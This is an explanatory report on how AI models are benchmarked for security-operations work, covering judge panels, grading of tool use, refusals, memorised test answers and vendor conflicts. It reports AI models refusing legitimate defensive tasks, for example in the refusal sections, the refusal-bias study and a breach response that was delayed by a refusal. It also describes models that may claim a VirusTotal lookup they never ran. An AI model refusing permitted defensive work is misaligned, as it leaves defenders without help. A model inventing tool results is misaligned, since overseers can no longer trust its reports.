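Wang and colleagues checked for favouritism by comparing each judge's scores with the average of the three. The GPT judge was the strictest and the other two were slightly lenient, but none gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. A strict judge has little effect on the ranking because it grades every model. Being on the panel doesn't seem to have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much, since it had the second-lowest detection score. Recalculating each model's score without the judge from its own family would be a simple further check.

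Any two judges gave the same score on 72–75% of the checkpoints. A security expert also graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The average difference between the expert's and judges' scores was 0.15 points, on scales of two or three points, and the correlation was 0.96. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

This is good evidence that the judges apply the checklist as a person would. But the expert used the same checklist, so the comparison can't show whether the checklist rewards the right things. If it gives too little credit for wiping and reinstalling a machine, the expert and the judges will both score that step too low.

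#### Grading the work

A final report can also describe work that the agent never did. Elastic, which sells security software, built a test around this problem. The test runs more than two dozen models in Elastic's own agent, with the same tools, data and 21 prompts, and records every tool call and its result. The prompts concern one staged intrusion and cover seven kinds of work, such as sorting alerts, hunting and writing detection rules.

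In one task, the model has to find out whether a file is malicious by looking up its hash on VirusTotal. A model might skip the lookup and still write that many antivirus engines flag the file. Elastic caps such an answer at 6 out of 10, even if it is correct. The company calls this rule "no tool call, no credit", although an answer with an invented lookup can still earn more than half the points.

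Elastic removes the models' names before grading and reports crashes separately instead of averaging them into the quality score. It also runs the automated workflows that models write to see whether they work. In Sec-ACE, a model judge reviews each software patch, and the benchmark also reports whether the original attack still succeeds and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests.

A record of tool calls shows that a lookup took place, but not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. Elastic's answer key also wrongly treats the EICAR file as malicious. EICAR is a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by agreement so that people can test them. A model that recognised its well-known hash and correctly reported a harmless test file would be marked wrong.

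Elastic's main finding is that models rank differently on different kinds of work. This is plausible, and Sec-ACE shows the same thing across attack, defence and repair. But each of Elastic's seven rankings is based on three prompts, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

A separate part of the test gives models about 95 alerts from eight intrusions and asks them to group the alerts by intrusion. Each intrusion took place on a different machine, so a program that sorted the alerts by machine would group them perfectly. The same program would split a real attack like Monday's, which moves from a workstation to a file server, into two intrusions.

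### When a model refuses

Claude Opus 4.7's published SecRespond scores leave out the one machine it refused to work on, which was infected by a worm that steals credentials. The choice has a large effect on its place in the ranking:

| Treatment of the refused machine | Opus 4.7's detection score | Rank among 23 models |
|---|---|---|
| Left out for Opus 4.7 only (as published) | 79.0% | 1st |
| Left out for every model | 79.0% | 1st |
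| Counted as zero | 71.1% | 8th |

Leaving out the machine that Opus 4.7 refused to investigate shows how well it investigates when it agrees to. Scoring the refusal as zero is closer to what a SOC with an infected server would experience, since a refusal is no more useful to the team than a blank report. But one refusal in ten machines is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.7 would refuse in practice. A report should give both scores and the number of refusals.

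Kassianik and colleagues count refusals on Cybench as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%, so its score measures Anthropic's rules rather than the model's skill. On BOTS it refused at some point in five of 93 attempts and still earned 88.4% of the points.

#### Refusing to attack and being good at defence

Ten of the 28 models on Sec-ACE have no attack scores. In eight cases, the provider refused the tasks or does not serve them. Yang and Karbasi report that these ten models hold seven of the eight best defence scores.

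If the ten were placed at random in the ranking, this would happen about once in 1,400 times. The most likely explanation is that the companies with the strongest models also have the strictest rules about attacks. The result does not suggest that refusing to attack makes a model better at defence, or that skill at one reduces skill at the other.

It does show that a missing attack score is no reason to rule out a model for defence, and that providers' restrictions on attack tasks did not stop these models from doing well on Sec-ACE's investigations.

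The two GPT-5.6 runs, before and after OpenAI verified the account, come closest to a direct test of how restrictions affect a model's score. Sol's Cybench score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after verification because it refused less often; it had refused 106 of the first 117 attempts. Its BOTS score fell, which fewer refusals can't explain, because no GPT-5.6 model had refused anything on BOTS in the first run. Luna's attack score also fell, from 79.5% to 72.6%, so something besides refusals had probably changed between the runs.

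#### Which defensive work gets refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that student defenders typed during a US competition while professional attackers were breaking into their systems. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so its refusal rates are out of date, but the pattern is still useful to anyone designing a test.

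| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Assessing software flaws | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

These figures include vague advice as well as outright refusals. A log-searching benchmark would not have revealed the problem, which may be why refusals were rare on BOTS.

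Telling models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Those requests may have been more sensitive to begin with, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and left the task the same, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to associate the claim with misuse. An agent's instructions usually describe its role in this way, and nobody is there to rephrase a refused request.

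Refusals also happen in real incidents. *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help with the forensic work, but the model refused, which delayed the response.

### Familiar questions and artificial logs

A model may know the answers to a public test before it sees any evidence. BOTS has been public since 2017. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (54.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (50.5%) each earned about half of the points without logs or tools, while GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 18.4% and Claude Fable 5 14.6%.

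Subtracting these figures from the main scores would not measure skill cleanly. A model that could recall an answer might also have found it in the logs, and a low score without logs may mean that the model declined to guess. Memory doesn't explain everything, because Terra recalled far less than GPT-5.5 but beat it by 11 points when both had tools. Still, because GPT-5.5 could answer some questions without logs, its 81% score on BOTS is no evidence that it would solve 81% of a new incident. Kassianik and colleagues recommend private test sets and fresh incidents.

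Newly generated logs avoid this problem, but their background activity may be too regular. APTInvestBench creates its logs with software based on EvidenceForge, a log generator from Cisco Talos. Running the same agents on a small set of real logs would show how much easier the generated ones are.

Many of the organisations that build these tests also sell related products. Alibaba, whose researchers helped to create SecRespond, makes the Qwen models that placed near the top on detection. All three judges come from Alibaba's competitors, which gives some protection against bias. In Cisco's announcement of Sec-ACE, a Stanford professor says that benchmarks should be independent of model developers and that Cisco is well placed to maintain one, but Cisco also develops security models. Elastic compares other companies' models and has little reason to favour any of them, but its scores apply to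 those models when used with Elastic's own agent and tools.

Even so, the results may be correct. Competitors can rerun Sec-ACE's tasks because the tasks and code are public, but customers who read only a vendor's summary have to trust it.

### One deployed system

SecRespond, APTInvestBench and the BOTS study compare models with one another, and SecRespond also compares them with a conventional scanner. None of the three has analysts work through the same cases, so a score of 48% could be far below or well above what a good analyst would achieve.

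Figures from working SOCs are scarce and usually come from vendors. At the Cisco Live conference in Amsterdam in 2026, Cisco used a system of agents to collect logs, look up threat intelligence and classify incidents. According to daily.dev's *Cisco Live Amsterdam 2026*, a summary of Cisco's own account, the system handled 179 incidents in a week. It dismissed 176 as false alarms and passed three to analysts, one of which was an attempt to bypass the login on cameras. All 176 dismissals were correct, according to the summary.

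If that is right, the system did well, and analysts had three reports to read instead of 179 incidents. A program that dismissed everything would still have been right 98.3% of the time, and three real threats are too few to estimate how often the system would miss one, even after a week without errors. The summary also omits who checked the dismissals and how, and no second team worked without the system for comparison.

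A trial could randomly assign incidents to analysts with and without the agent, then have other analysts review every case without knowing which group handled it. A SOC would learn far more from comparing the two groups' missed attacks, false alarms and hours of work than from a leaderboard.

### How practitioners choose a model

A SOC that can't run such a trial can still test models on its own work. In *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026), Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model received 80,054 log records covering six hours at an invented company and had to rate them from 0 (real) to 100 (generated). The records were generated, so a higher score was better.

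Four copies of the model worked on the logs separately, each in a different role, such as threat hunter or network analyst. The average of their answers was the result for that round, and each combination had five rounds. Bianco chose this task because it uses the same tools and techniques as an investigation and produces a single number.

More reasoning effort often raised the cost without improving the score, and sometimes the score fell. But the task has a serious weakness as a measure of skill because it included no real logs for comparison, so a model that called everything fake would have scored 100. If extra reasoning made a model less confident, its score would drop even if its judgement had improved.

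The way Bianco measured cost and consistency is more widely useful. The cost of each usable result includes failed attempts and retries, so a model that often refuses or crashes becomes more expensive instead of disappearing from the average. Consistency is the gap between the median score and the lowest. Suppose two models have these scores over five rounds:

| Model | Scores | Median | Gap to the lowest |
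|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 90, 88, 85, 40 | 88 | 48 |
| B | 82, 81, 80, 79, 78 | 80 | 2 |

Model A has the better median score, but a SOC might well prefer Model B because nobody knows in advance which of A's investigations will be the bad one.

Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* recommends that security teams collect a small set of typical cases and run each several times with the prompts and tools their analysts use. They should record quality, cost, time, consistency and the share of usable answers, then rule out any model that fails to meet a minimum standard on any of these. They should repeat the tests regularly because models and prices change. The GPT-5.6 results suggest doing so even when the model's name stays the same.
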